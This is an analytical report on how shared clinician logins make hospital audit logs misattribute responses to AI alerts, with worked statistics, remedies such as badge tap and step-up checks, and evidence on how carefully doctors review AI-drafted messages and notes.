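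The main practical difficulty is that some recommendations are rare. At the San Diego rate of 1.65 sepsis alerts a month, an observer who followed one nurse would need about ten years to see 200 of them. The observer could work much faster by standing at the shared computers, counting responses under every account, and including more frequent recommendations. A hospital can also use all saved entries as a stand-in if it assumes that people don't change their login habits when an alert appears. For the rare alerts, someone can telephone the ward soon after each response appears in the log and ask who gave it, as the Singapore team did for room visits.

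Observers need to choose computers and hours at random, including nights and weekends, because they will learn little about what happens at other times if they visit only on weekday mornings.

Because logged times can be off by a minute, an observer who matches on time alone may pick the wrong row at a busy computer. The sample log that Rule, Chiang and Hribar print has a column for the computer, and a hospital whose log lacks one should expect some entries that nobody can match. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, which traces how doctors responded to alerts, advises researchers to plan on downloading log data before a site deletes them. Acting out the 02:10 case in a test copy of the record system before the first shift would show exactly which rows the case produces.

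*Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much effort observation takes. One observer, who had practised with written definitions, followed 20 emergency doctors for a shift each, 150 hours in all, using a tablet that timed every change of task to the second. A single observer was enough to study how doctors spend their time. Deciding whose decision a log entry represents takes more judgement, so two observers should watch some of the same shifts to see whether they agree.

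When staff enter things late, an observer can see who types the entry but will have to ask who made the decision. Interviewees in *A Qualitative Exploration of Workarounds*, a study of mental health hospitals, said they often updated a patient's record hours or even days after the event.

### A worked example

Suppose that the AI system on the invented ward makes suggestions often enough for observers to watch 200 responses that the log places under Dr A's name. Dr A made 140 of them and other people made 60. The misattributed share, written *s*, is the fraction of entries under an account that someone else made:

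*s* = 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

With 200 entries, the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 37%. This assumes the entries are independent, which is optimistic. A nurse who finds an open session may make a dozen entries before leaving, so the 60 wrong names could come from only a few occasions. If this clustering reduced the sample to the equivalent of 67 independent entries, the interval would widen to roughly 20% to 42%.

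The override rate in the log is then a mixture of two groups' behaviour:

logged rate = (1 − *s*) × Dr A's true rate + *s* × the others' rate

If Dr A overrides 10% of recommendations and the others override 50%, the override rate logged under Dr A's name is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%. Out of 200 recommendations, Dr A overrode 14 and the others overrode 30, for a total of 44. Anyone who reads the log will think Dr A rejects the AI's recommendations more than twice as often as Dr A really does.

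Knowing *s* alone is not enough to correct the figure. Rearranging the formula gives:

Dr A's true rate = (logged rate − *s* × the others' rate) ÷ (1 − *s*)

If the others never override, all the recorded overrides are Dr A's, and Dr A's true rate is 22% ÷ 0.7, or about 31%. If the others override 73% of the time, all the recorded overrides are theirs, and Dr A's rate is zero. So with the others' rate unknown, Dr A's true rate could be anything from 0 to 31%. If *s* is 37%, the top of its interval, the upper limit rises to 35%.

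Observers should therefore record the response as well as the person. In this example they would have seen Dr A override 14 of 140 recommendations, which gives an estimate of 10% for the true rate, with an interval from about 6% to 16%. That is much more useful than 0 to 31%, and recording the response takes no extra hours of observation.

The 30% is also an average over all of Dr A's entries. For overrides the figure is 68%, because other people made 30 of the 44. Without other information, an override in Dr A's log is therefore more likely to be someone else's than Dr A's.

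### Rankings and retraining

Suppose Dr B always logs out and overrides 15% of recommendations. The log shows override rates of 22% for Dr A and 15% for Dr B, so a manager who ranks the doctors by these rates will put them in the wrong order.

Sharing can also hide a real difference between doctors. If two doctors override 5% and 45% of the time, and 30% of the entries under each name come from colleagues who override 25% of the time, their logged rates will be 11% and 39%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. When both accounts have the same share *s* of borrowed entries, and the colleagues' override rate is the same for both, the gap is multiplied by 1 − *s*. A doctor who accepts everything, or rejects everything, will look closer to average than they are.

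Hospitals already give doctors individual scores from log data. In a trial reported in *Effect of Tailored Coaching on Physicians' Electronic Health Record Proficiency*, Khairat, Chourasia and colleagues (2023) gave 34 paediatricians an hour of coaching each, based on their own log-derived figures. They state that they didn't independently verify the log's accuracy. A wrong score in that trial would lead to an hour of badly aimed advice, and the coach asked each doctor whether the figures matched their experience, so they could object. A wrong score in a league table of overrides used for performance reviews would do more harm, and the doctor might not be asked about it.

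Some figures are accurate even when the log names the wrong person. The ward overrode 44 of those 200 recommendations whoever clicked the button, so a hospital can use the log to check whether staff reject the AI unusually often. Comparisons between doctors and nurses are unreliable, because a decision made in someone else's open session may be counted in the wrong group.

The same distinction applies when a developer retrains an AI system on overrides, treating each one as a sign that the recommendation was wrong. A wrong name does no harm if the training data leave out who responded, but it matters if the developer gives more weight to senior doctors' overrides. In the example, more than two thirds of the overrides under Dr A's name would get a doctor's weight without reflecting a doctor's judgement. Those judgements may be no worse, since a nurse who has just seen the patient may know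 more than a doctor who hasn't, but the developer would be wrong about whose judgement the system was learning from. False double-checking adds another error, because one person's opinion enters the data as agreement between two people.

Personalised alerts are riskier still, because a system that learned to hide the alerts Dr A usually dismisses would have learned largely from what other people did in Dr A's session.

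### Automatic signs of sharing

Software can search the whole log for suspicious patterns, which is far cheaper than posting observers. *Password sharing in healthcare exposes IAM gaps in access control*, from the trade site NHIMG, lists logins from different locations in short succession as a common sign of sharing. Checking for this requires a location for every login. *Healthcare Worker Contact Networks and the Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Infections* describes a hospital with more than 17,000 terminals and a log that records the room, the user, and the login and logout times. A program could compare the time between two logins on the same account with the time it takes to walk between the rooms.

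Overlapping sessions can have innocent explanations, since clinicians may also open the record on a phone or a laptop at home. Overlaps also appear only if the system keeps both sessions open. *Common intrusion factors and improvement measures* lists limits on simultaneous access as a safeguard, and a hospital that applies them will never see an overlap. Researchers can also remove overlaps from the data. Sinha and colleagues ended a session's recorded time when its owner logged in at another computer, to avoid counting the same time twice.

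Another sign of sharing is activity under the login of someone who is off shift. Sinha and colleagues matched their 91 clinician-days of record use with the unit's schedule and found a shift for only 45, so a rule that flagged every off-shift day would have flagged the other 46, about half. Some of those could be cases of sharing, but doctors have many ordinary reasons to open the record off duty. The emergency doctors Henreid and colleagues followed spent a median of 1.3 hours in the record after their shifts, mostly on the kind of work that doctors finish at home.

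More elaborate software learns how each user works and flags a sudden change. Compliance and Ethics' *How We Used Behavioral Analytics To Detect Password Sharing*, a promotional article, describes this approach. To support a claim of accuracy, the vendor would need to count the cases the software missed, which requires outside evidence. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* describes a test on a simulated year of logs from an invented hospital with 53 employees. A simulation is useful for comparing algorithms, but it includes only the kinds of misbehaviour that the programmer thought of.

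Unusual behaviour can also come from the right person. In *Detecting Risky Authentication Using the OpenID Connect Token Exchange Time*, researchers timed logins by 153 users at an IT company and flagged any that took at least 67% longer than usual. Some of the flagged logins were slow only because the user was on a mobile hotspot.

None of these methods is likely to catch the 02:10 entry. Dr A was on shift and had just used that computer, the patient was on the same ward, and dismissing an alert takes one click, which is too little activity to look unusual. When two people take turns at one computer, the log shows no overlapping sessions, and no logout if the second person arrives before the screen locks. In the intensive care unit that Sinha and colleagues studied, screens took between 5 and 15 minutes to lock. The log would look suspicious only if Dr A had logged in somewhere else within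 a minute or two, but Dr A was at a bedside.

Location tags might help by showing that Dr A was in another patient's room at 02:10. They would not identify the person at the keyboard, and they work only if staff wear them and keep them charged. Ho and colleagues excluded 50 of the 212 staff on the rota because of problems with their tags.

A hospital can find out how much its automatic checks miss by running them on entries that observers have already classified. If the software flagged 6 of the 60 wrong names in the worked example, it would be missing 90% of them on that ward, and a report of "no suspicious logins" would be very weak evidence that the log was accurate. The flags are still useful for choosing where to send observers next, as long as the hospital doesn't treat those wards as typical.

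### Observer effects and staff privacy

People who know that someone is watching the keyboard will probably log out more often, so the measured share is likely to be too low. Rule, Melnick and Apathy describe direct observation as slow, expensive and prone to this kind of bias. The audit log can help detect the bias because it records logouts. If staff log out 40 times a night when the observer is there and 15 times on similar nights when nobody is, the observer has changed their behavior. The hospital can then discard the first few shifts and continue observing until the two numbers are close, or report the result as a minimum.

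Whether staff answer honestly depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. Ho and colleagues expected truthful reports because the wards strictly enforced the use of protective equipment, so nobody risked quarantine or a reprimand by admitting they had entered a room. A nurse who admits to using Dr A's session has no such protection unless the hospital provides it. Henreid and colleagues obtained ethics approval and every doctor's written consent, and their observer stayed outside patients' rooms. Staying outside protects patients but leaves out bedside computers. To cover those, a hospital would have to ask patients' permission or rely on asking staff afterwards.

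Observers can write codes instead of names, and the hospital can destroy the list linking codes to names once someone has matched the entries to the log. Managers then receive only a figure for the ward, such as 30%, with no names attached. However, nobody can then correct an individual doctor's override rate, because the correction needs that doctor's own *s* and the override rate of whoever else used the account. If a ward's figure is high, a simpler option is to stop comparing individuals there until the hospital has fixed the logins.

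Observers also need a rule for emergencies. An observer who watched the nurse dismiss the 02:10 alert would know that Dr A had never seen it. The hospital should decide beforehand that observers will speak up at once in such cases, even though this spoils that night's data, and should tell staff about this rule when it asks for their consent.

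## Making login fast enough that staff need not share

A hospital can reduce how often its log names the wrong person by making login faster, because staff have less reason to use a colleague's session if logging in as themselves takes only a few seconds. But a faster login doesn't help a student who has no account, so the hospital has to match each remedy to the causes it found on the ward.

### Accounts that work on the first day

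Hospitals can prepare for most newcomers. A medical school knows its students' placements weeks ahead, and the hospital has contracts and rotas for its residents. The IT department can use those records to create accounts with start and end dates, and newcomers can collect a working badge at induction. Hassidim and colleagues blamed login borrowing among students and interns partly on slow registration, so having accounts ready should remove that reason. We can't tell from their survey how much sharing would fall, because they didn't ask what people did once their accounts arrived.

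The lists will miss an agency nurse called at six in the evening to cover that night's shift, so somebody on site needs the authority to issue an account in a few minutes. Accounts also have to be closed on time. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals* (2026), written for the staff who oversee the use of records, tells organisations to remove access when people leave or no longer need it. An account left open after its owner leaves is easy to borrow, because the owner won't notice the extra entries.

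Expired passwords lock out people who do have accounts. Koppel and colleagues describe physicians who visit a hospital once a month and can spend as long renewing a password at the help desk as they spend treating patients. Quick resets would help these physicians, but they also help impostors. In a survey of 700 IT and security managers in health care and manufacturing, 28% of organisations had confirmed an unauthorised attempt to recover, reset or unlock an account in the past year (Pogorelec, 2026, *Your frontline workers have a workaround for that MFA prompt*).

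Liang (2026), in *Authentication friction disrupts frontline work, drives security workarounds*, attributes this survey to Imprivata, which sells login systems to hospitals, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passwordless login. Both benefit when managers worry about passwords. A hospital that speeds up resets still needs a good way to check who is asking. A charge nurse who knows the locked-out colleague by sight can vouch for them in person, which is harder to fake than a text message.

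### Permissions that follow the rota

When a resident moves from cardiology to surgery, a record system that takes permissions from the rota can switch the resident's access overnight, with no form to fill in. Keeping permissions up to date was one of three aims of an NHS login programme that the UK government announced in *£40 million investment to reduce NHS staff login times* (2020).

An abrupt switch would cut the resident off from last month's patients, whom colleagues may still ask about, so the old access should continue for a few weeks. Some people also hold several jobs. Koppel and colleagues give the example of an infectious disease physician who needs the pharmacy system because he or she sits on the committee that reviews medication errors. They also mention hospitals where nurses log in sometimes as nurses and sometimes as doctors. There the log has to record the role as well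 as the name, or a later reader won't know in what capacity someone answered an AI alert. Every role that the hospital expects to answer an alert needs permission to do so.

For situations the rota does not cover, Hassidim and colleagues proposed giving each role in the record system an extra option that grants full permissions for a single action. Using it would automatically notify a senior physician or the information security officer. A junior doctor alone at night could then order an urgent treatment from their own account, and a senior doctor would review the decision afterwards.

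The proposal resembles the "break-glass" controls in the NHS England guidance, under which a user who opens a record outside their usual patients gives a reason and the organisation checks it later. But those controls mostly govern reading, while Hassidim and colleagues would let the user act, and a wrong order can kill a patient before anyone reads the notice.

They didn't test the idea. A hospital that tries it should probably exclude a few dangerous orders and send the notice to a senior who is on duty. It should also require a badge at the moment of use, because otherwise someone in Dr A's open session could take an emergency action in Dr A's name. The notices will also show which permissions are missing. If residents use the option every night for the same kind of order, their ordinary role should allow that order.

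### Single sign-on and badge tap

Staff with the right account may still have to enter passwords repeatedly, because hospital software comes from many suppliers and each program can require its own login. Some NHS staff had to log in to as many as 15 systems. With single sign-on, the user proves their identity once, and the software logs them in to the other programs.

Tapping a badge shortens that one login as well. A reader attached to the computer detects a radio tag in the staff badge and passes on the user's credentials. The idea is at least two decades old. *Evaluation of a proximity card authentication system for health care settings* (Fontaine, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) cites Bardram's 2005 article, *The trouble with login*, among works on why clinicians share sessions and how proximity cards might help. The 2016 study followed a pilot at the University of Michigan, where the readers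 worked at about 5 centimetres and a second tap locked the screen.

A badge alone would let in anyone who found it, so these systems also ask for a password or PIN at the start. In Michigan, clinicians had to type their password at each computer, and could then log in there with just a tap for four hours. A nurse who used six computers during a 12-hour shift might have typed it 18 times. One staff member wrote that "the stupid thing never works". Fontaine and colleagues suspect that some users didn't know they had to type their password at each new computer.

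Gellert, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Time Savings and Financial Value of Workstation Single Sign-On*, describe a product that requires a password or PIN only at the first login of the shift, then accepts badge taps for four to 13 hours. The longest setting covers a whole night shift, but someone who finds a badge lost early in the evening could use it to log in until morning unless the loss is reported.

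Badge tap also helps less when an important program doesn't support single sign-on. The Michigan clinicians opened one such obstetric program at almost every login, so they still had to type a password after tapping their badges.

### How much time faster login saves

The UK government's announcement gives the example of Alder Hey hospital in Liverpool, where single sign-on cut the time for logging in to several systems from 1 minute 45 seconds to 10 seconds. With about 5,000 logins a day, the saving is:

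95 seconds × 5,000 = 475,000 seconds ≈ 132 hours a day

The government's figures of "almost 5,000" logins and "over 130 hours" saved a day are consistent, since 4,926 logins are enough to save 130 hours, or about eleven 12-hour shifts. The total is right only if each login used to take the full 1 minute 45 seconds, and someone who needed a single program would have saved less. The announcement doesn't explain who timed the logins or how many they timed.

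| Source | How it measured time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, Alder Hey | Not stated | 1 min 45 s before, 10 s after |
| Gellert and colleagues, 55 hospitals in the UK and Ireland | Stopwatch, usually before and after installation | Login to the desktop 60.5% shorter on average, login to applications 51.2% shorter |
| Earlier US study, which Gellert and colleagues cite | Time to reconnect to a session | 29.3 s before, 8.9 s after |
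| Fontaine and colleagues, two Michigan units | Staff opinion | Share who called login slow fell from 37% to 12% |

The British and Irish study is the largest of these. An engineer and a nurse who specialises in computing timed two or three logins by each of three to five clinicians per unit. The reduction in login time varied from 11.6% to 91.6% between hospitals, depending largely on how slow the old system had been. Three authors work for Imprivata, whose product the hospitals had installed, and the lead author advises the company. Hospital managers chose the units, and the authors acknowledge that this favoured places with the most to gain. The logins were timed on weekdays between 7am and 6pm, so the study can't show how the system works at night.

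The study's headline figure is an average saving of 316 hours per clinician per year, but its totals of 3,342,253 hours saved among 43,856 clinicians give about 76 hours each. One English trust, East Cheshire, has 3% of the clinicians and 22% of the hours. That works out to 486 hours per clinician, or about forty 12-hour shifts a year, although the team had timed logins there only in the emergency department. Without East Cheshire, the average falls from 76 to 62 hours.

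Even the figure of 62 hours overstates the time saved. Gellert and colleagues asked clinicians how many times they would log in per shift if they used no workarounds, and based the old login time on that number. A nurse who worked all night in other people's open sessions was not spending that time logging in, so a faster system can't save it. On a ward where everyone shares logins, badge tap might save very little time and still make the log much more accurate.

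### Whether faster login reduces sharing

There is much less evidence on whether faster login reduces sharing than on how much time it saves. Fontaine and colleagues asked about sharing five months before and three months after readers were installed on about 120 computers in a birth centre and an obstetrics clinic. Before installation, 24 of 71 respondents (33.8%) reported using a computer under another person's login. Afterwards, 2 of 33 (6.1%) did. The share who said that others had used their login fell from 31.0% to 6.1%.

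The drop looks impressive, but the two questions covered different periods. The earlier one asked whether people had *ever* used another person's login, and the later one asked only about the three months since installation. Suppose that nothing had changed, and that each person had a 6.1% chance of borrowing a login in any three months. After *n* such periods, the share who had ever borrowed one would be:

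1 − (1 − 0.061)^*n*

This reaches 33.8% when *n* is about 6.6, or after about 20 months in the job, so the badge readers may have had no effect.

That calculation unrealistically assumes everyone is equally likely to borrow, and some people may have answered the first question about their current habits. Two written comments do suggest a real change. One respondent thought the readers had "cut down on people charting/logged in on someone else", and another said they were more likely to sign out. But fewer than half as many people answered the second time, and because the replies were anonymous, nobody can tell whether the habitual sharers had dropped out.

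The other evidence is weaker. According to Pogorelec, organisations in the vendor survey that mixed passwords with passwordless methods reported credential sharing at twice the rate of those that mainly used passwordless login. These were managers' impressions, and organisations that have replaced their passwords may also have more money and better computers. NHS England's guidance says single sign-on can reduce password sharing but cites no study. Login effort does seem to affect clinicians' behaviour in other ways. In *Influences on Emergency Clinician Use of Health Information Exchange*, American emergency clinicians were more willing to look up records from other hospitals when single sign-on opened them with one click, and less willing when the system kept logging them out.

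Nobody appears to have counted the log entries under the wrong name before and after a hospital made login faster. A hospital could do this by installing readers on half its wards first and posting observers on all of them. If the misattributed share fell from 30% of 200 entries to 15% of another 200, the 95% intervals would be about 24% to 37% and 11% to 21%, which don't overlap. The hospital would need more entries if they came in clusters. If the share didn't fall similarly on the wards without readers, the readers would be the likely explanation.

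### Sessions that follow the user and lock behind them

A quick login is less useful if the clinician then has to find the patient again. In a virtual desktop, the session runs on a server and the ward computer only displays it, so a clinician can tap in at another computer and find the same chart open. This removes most of the reason for leaving a sweater on a computer to reserve it. If the clinician left the previous screen unlocked, the system should lock it when they tap in elsewhere, instead of refusing the new login.

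Gellert and colleagues describe two other arrangements. A multi-user desktop keeps several people's sessions on one computer and switches between them. A kiosk leaves the computer running under a generic account, while each person logs in to the individual programs. Before relying on a kiosk, a hospital should test whether a second person's tap changes the user name in the health record.

Sessions that resume where they stopped can cause clinical mistakes. Koppel and colleagues cite their earlier research in which physicians ordered medicines for the wrong patient because the computer was still open on someone else's chart. A session that follows a clinician to another computer reopens the last patient's chart, so the patient's name needs to be prominent after each move.

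**Automatic logout.** Sensors can lock a screen when its user walks away. The ones that clinicians covered with cups seem to have detected only whether something was in front of the computer. On the invented ward, such a sensor might have locked the screen after Dr A left, but it would have kept the session open if the nurse had sat down first. A sensor that looked for Dr A's own badge or wristband would have locked the screen even if the nurse was sitting there. Long-range sensors have trouble when several people stand close together, as they do on a ward round, and Fontaine and colleagues cite a report of this. The short range of the Michigan readers avoided the problem, but staff had to remember to tap out, which Dr A might have forgotten to do in a hurry.

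**Fingerprints and passkeys.** Staff can't lend each other a fingerprint, but gloves make fingerprints hard to scan. In the vendor survey, logging in with gloves or protective equipment tied with delays in switching devices and users as the most common difficulty. A passkey is a login credential that stays on a device and works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't capture it. To use passkeys on a shared computer, staff would need to keep them on something they carry, such as a badge or a phone. Clinicians in *Enhancing Privacy Controls for Patients* worried about having to use a phone for routine logins, especially when sessions timed out, and one remarked that "every micro second counts". Staff can also go on sharing passwords if the passwords still work, and 45% of the surveyed organisations that used passkeys had kept a password alongside them.

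**Time-outs.** Most hospitals in Gellert and colleagues' study lock an idle screen after two, five or 10 minutes. An Australian nurse quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives* had to sign in repeatedly and complained that the IT department would not extend the limit. US health data rules call for some form of automatic logoff but set no time limit, so a hospital can choose different limits for different places. Two minutes may suit a corridor where visitors pass, and a locked staff office can have a longer one. In a resuscitation room, the chart could stay visible throughout, and staff would need to tap only before entering something.

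Dr A left at 01:55 and the nurse arrived at 02:10, so a 10-minute limit would have closed the session unless somebody had used the computer in between. Shorter limits mean more logins, but badge tap makes each one faster. At the speeds in the American study, reconnecting 40 times in a shift takes almost 20 minutes with the old login and about six with the new one.

### A badge tap for the 02:10 alert

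All these measures can fail on a given night, and some sessions will still be open when someone else sits down. A step-up check is a short extra proof of identity at one important action. The nurse at 02:10 would click to dismiss the deterioration alert, a box would ask for a badge, and the nurse would tap. The log would then have a row like this:

| Time | Session | Badge | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
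| 02:10 | dr.a | nurse.c | Patient 3342, deterioration alert overridden |

Anyone reading this row the next morning would know that Dr A's session was open and that the nurse's badge was used to dismiss the alert, and could ask the nurse about the loose sensor. The tap should also switch the session to the nurse's account, so that whatever the nurse does next is recorded under the right name.

The hospital has to choose what triggers the check. Imprivata (2026) advertises software that estimates risk from the location, the device and the user's behaviour, and requires more proof of identity when the risk seems high. The software would probably have missed this case, because Dr A was on shift and the nurse used the same computer on the same ward. A fixed rule requiring a tap to dismiss any deterioration alert would have caught it.

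But if only dismissals need a tap, staff can avoid it by choosing another answer. A nurse in a hurry might click "will notify MD immediately" without meaning it, or leave the chart without answering, as some nurses did in San Diego. The log would have fewer wrong names but less truthful answers. It is safer to require the tap for every answer, and to watch whether the share of unanswered alerts rises after the check begins.

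The check must also not delay care. If the reader is broken or the nurse has forgotten the badge, the system should accept the response and record that nobody confirmed the identity. An investigator will then know to ask who responded, instead of wrongly assuming it was Dr A.

### Will staff work around the check?

Hassidim and colleagues warn that stronger authentication can make matters worse, because staff may leave smart cards for one another just as they share passwords, and fingerprint checks may drive them back to paper forms. The covered sensors are a reason to take this warning seriously. A return to paper would be especially bad for the log, because someone would have to type up the notes later, possibly entering another person's handwritten notes under their own name.

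The design of the check can make some of these workarounds less attractive. Staff can leave a card in a slot, by accident or on purpose, but a tap reader has no slot. The Michigan badges also opened doors in some clinical areas, so anyone who left theirs at a computer would soon need it. Nurses in *Designing privacy-friendly digital whiteboards for mediation of clinical progress* were content to swipe a card and enter a PIN, which they already did all day, but some found inserting a card less convenient. Participants generally accepted a check if it seemed proportionate to the information it protected.

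When a hospital adds a check, it should also drop another demand, such as the quarterly password change, to free up some of its staff's compliance budget. The doubled rate of login sharing in organisations that mix old and new methods suggests the same, though the figure comes from a vendor.

Some evasion will leave the same signs in the records as a shared login, such as use while the owner is off shift. But a badge lent to a colleague on the same shift will look normal.

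### Which alerts justify a check

The burden of a check depends on how often staff must do it. At the San Diego rate of 1.65 sepsis alerts per nurse per month, a 10-second check would take each nurse about 17 seconds a month. If a medication system showed 60 minor warnings per shift, the same check would take 10 minutes of every shift, and staff would soon look for a way round it.

The check is most worthwhile when a wrong dismissal could seriously harm the patient and when one person's answer hides the alert from everyone else, as it could in San Diego. Deterioration alerts, sepsis alerts and high-risk overrides that need a senior doctor's approval all meet both conditions. To keep one person from both entering and approving an override, the system should ask for the senior doctor's badge and refuse the one used to enter the override.

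For routine reminders and easily reversed suggestions, the hospital can skip the badge tap and count responses by ward rather than by person. Frequent alerts about serious dangers are harder to handle. If most of them are false, the hospital should first raise the alert threshold or improve the model, because staff who had to tap a badge for every false alarm would lose patience before a real one came.

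## Recording work entered on someone else's behalf, by people or by AI

A badge check can show who is at the keyboard, but not whose decision they are entering. When Dr A phones in an order and the nurse on the invented ward types it, the log names Dr A only if the record system has a field for who gave the order and the nurse fills it in.

### Open delegation and hidden proxy entry

Hospitals depend on proxy entry, which means recording work on someone else's behalf, and most of it is legitimate. In open delegation, the typist uses their own account, the entry names the person they are acting for, and that person later confirms it. For example, a nurse might enter a telephone order from the nurse's own account, naming Dr A as the prescriber, and Dr A signs it in the morning. Proxy entry is hidden when the record leaves out one of those people or names the wrong one. If the nurse enters the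 order from Dr A's logged-in session, the log shows Dr A ordering the drug and leaves out the nurse.

A medical scribe listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's note. *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment* (Pranaat, Mohan and colleagues, 2017) describes the rules for scribes held at the time by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. Scribes were to chart at the provider's direction and should not place orders, and physicians had to authenticate every note a scribe wrote.

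The physician's check matters because scribes' notes vary widely. Pranaat and colleagues had five experienced scribes watch the same three recorded consultations and write them up in a copy of the record system. For the first consultation, the researchers' reference note contained 50 facts from the patient's history. The scribes recorded between 10 and 34 of them, and added between 3 and 13 facts that the reference note lacked. Some of this variation reflects different opinions about what belongs in a note, but 26% of all the facts the scribes wrote down appeared in only one scribe's note. A physician who signs without reading is therefore vouching for a note that another scribe would have written quite differently. The experiment was small, and it ended before any physician could correct the notes.

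A nurse who takes an order by telephone may mishear it, and the doctor may not see what the nurse typed until hours later. The record system should therefore let the nurse enter the order as "given by Dr A, entered by nurse C, awaiting signature". The nurse can then give an urgent drug at once, and anyone who opens the chart can see that Dr A has not yet confirmed the order.

**Trainees.** When a trainee writes a note and a senior doctor countersigns it, the record should name both, because they have done different things. US rules already allow an electronic prescription for a controlled drug, such as an opioid, to list a supervisor only if it makes clear who is the supervisor and who is the prescriber (FindLaw, *Requirements for creating a controlled substance prescription*). If the trainee writes the note under the senior doctor's login, the senior doctor appears to have examined a patient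 they may never have met.

A doctor may sign a colleague's unfinished notes because the colleague has gone home or left the hospital. The signer can honestly state that they have read the notes, but not that they examined the patient. In the hospital where the thumbprint scanner recognised only one doctor, that doctor's mark on a death certificate did not show that they had treated the patient.

### What a signature attests

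A signature identifies the person responsible for an entry. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists write that a clinician who uses an AI scribe "remains fully responsible for what is signed". The software company Enterprise Health explains in its guide to the controlled-drug rules, *Prescriber Responsibilities & Transmission Requirements*, that a prescriber is responsible for a faulty prescription even if someone else entered it at the prescriber's direction.

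A signature on a clinical note doesn't show who wrote it, whether the signer read it, or whether the signer saw the patient, which makes it hard to find the cause of a mistake. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a clinician asks whether the person who reviewed the note too carelessly or the AI's developer is responsible for an error. The signature shows who has to answer the patient's complaint, but to prevent similar errors the hospital needs to know whether the AI got it wrong, the doctor introduced the mistake, or a scribe misheard.

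A record system could reduce the ambiguity by offering more than one kind of signature. A single "sign" button doesn't distinguish between "I wrote this", "I examined the patient and agree" and "I have read this on behalf of an absent colleague". Choosing between them takes an extra click, so the option makes most sense where countersignatures are routine.

### Do doctors check AI drafts before sending them?

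Many record systems now draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. The doctor can edit the draft, discard it or send it unchanged. In each case, the patient receives a message under the doctor's name.

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts in a 2025 simulation, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They asked 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes,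 as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, and on average the doctors missed two thirds of them, according to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

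The two sets of percentages also show that doctors can edit a draft without correcting its errors. If at least 65% missed a given error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, then at least 20%, or four doctors out of 20, edited the message but left the error in. A log that recorded only whether the draft was edited would make those four look like careful reviewers.

The study doesn't show how often real patients receive wrong advice, because the researchers chose to put errors in 22% of the drafts and no patient was waiting for an answer. Doctors might take more care with a patient they know, or less at the end of a day with 60 messages to clear. The study also included only 20 doctors, but 19 of them let at least one error through, so the misses weren't limited to a careless few.

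In ordinary use, staff often ignore AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed audit logs for 75 health professionals in a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Changes to the instructions given to the AI raised use from 12% to 20%. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff had to choose whether to start from the draft, a blank reply or their usual reply screen. The logs could therefore show whether someone began with the AI's words, but not how many of those words reached the patient.

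The low use is consistent with the simulation, because doctors there had to deal with all 18 drafts, while the New York staff could skip the poor ones. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that use was also low in other live pilots and that nearly all drafts needed edits before clinicians sent them.

Editing takes time, which gives doctors a reason to skip it. Researchers at Dartmouth College compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, according to Patient Care (2026). They warn in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". Adapting the drafts to each doctor's writing style improved accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%. Better drafts will help patients, but they may make the remaining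 errors harder to catch. Biro and colleagues suspected that doctors had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

### How far clinicians edit AI notes

An ambient AI scribe does the job of a human scribe: it records a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then edits and signs. The best figures on editing come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report two separate measurements from the pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.

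The physicians rated 356 of their own draft notes for errors. In 19 of them (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it, such as a wrong instruction about a diabetes drug. If that rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts contained such an error.

The vendor supplied the second measurement, the share of each draft's words that physicians changed, for 960 notes. The median was 9%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average, while another changed 69.3%.

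Physicians may have read some of the 143 unedited notes carefully and found nothing to change, since they had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. A high percentage of words changed doesn't prove care either, because a physician may rewrite the style and miss a wrong dose. The percentage is also a crude measure. Changing "is" to "is not" in a 200-word note counts as a 0.5% change, while cutting a wordy draft to a third of its length can count as changing more words than the final note contains.

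What clinicians change in AI drafts is more informative than how much they change. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues compared 314 AI drafts with the final notes of 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine. An algorithm marked every insertion, deletion and replacement, and eight coders sorted the changes, grouped into 713 edits, by subject. Of these edits, 40% concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medicines and 26% diagnoses, with some counted under more than one heading. Fewer than one in eight concerned terminology. In an example from the coding guide, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump" twice daily, which makes no sense for that epilepsy drug, to "Keppra 500 mg". The coders agreed only moderately well with one another. The sample included only notes that clinicians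 had edited, so the percentages don't show how often clinicians edit drafts.

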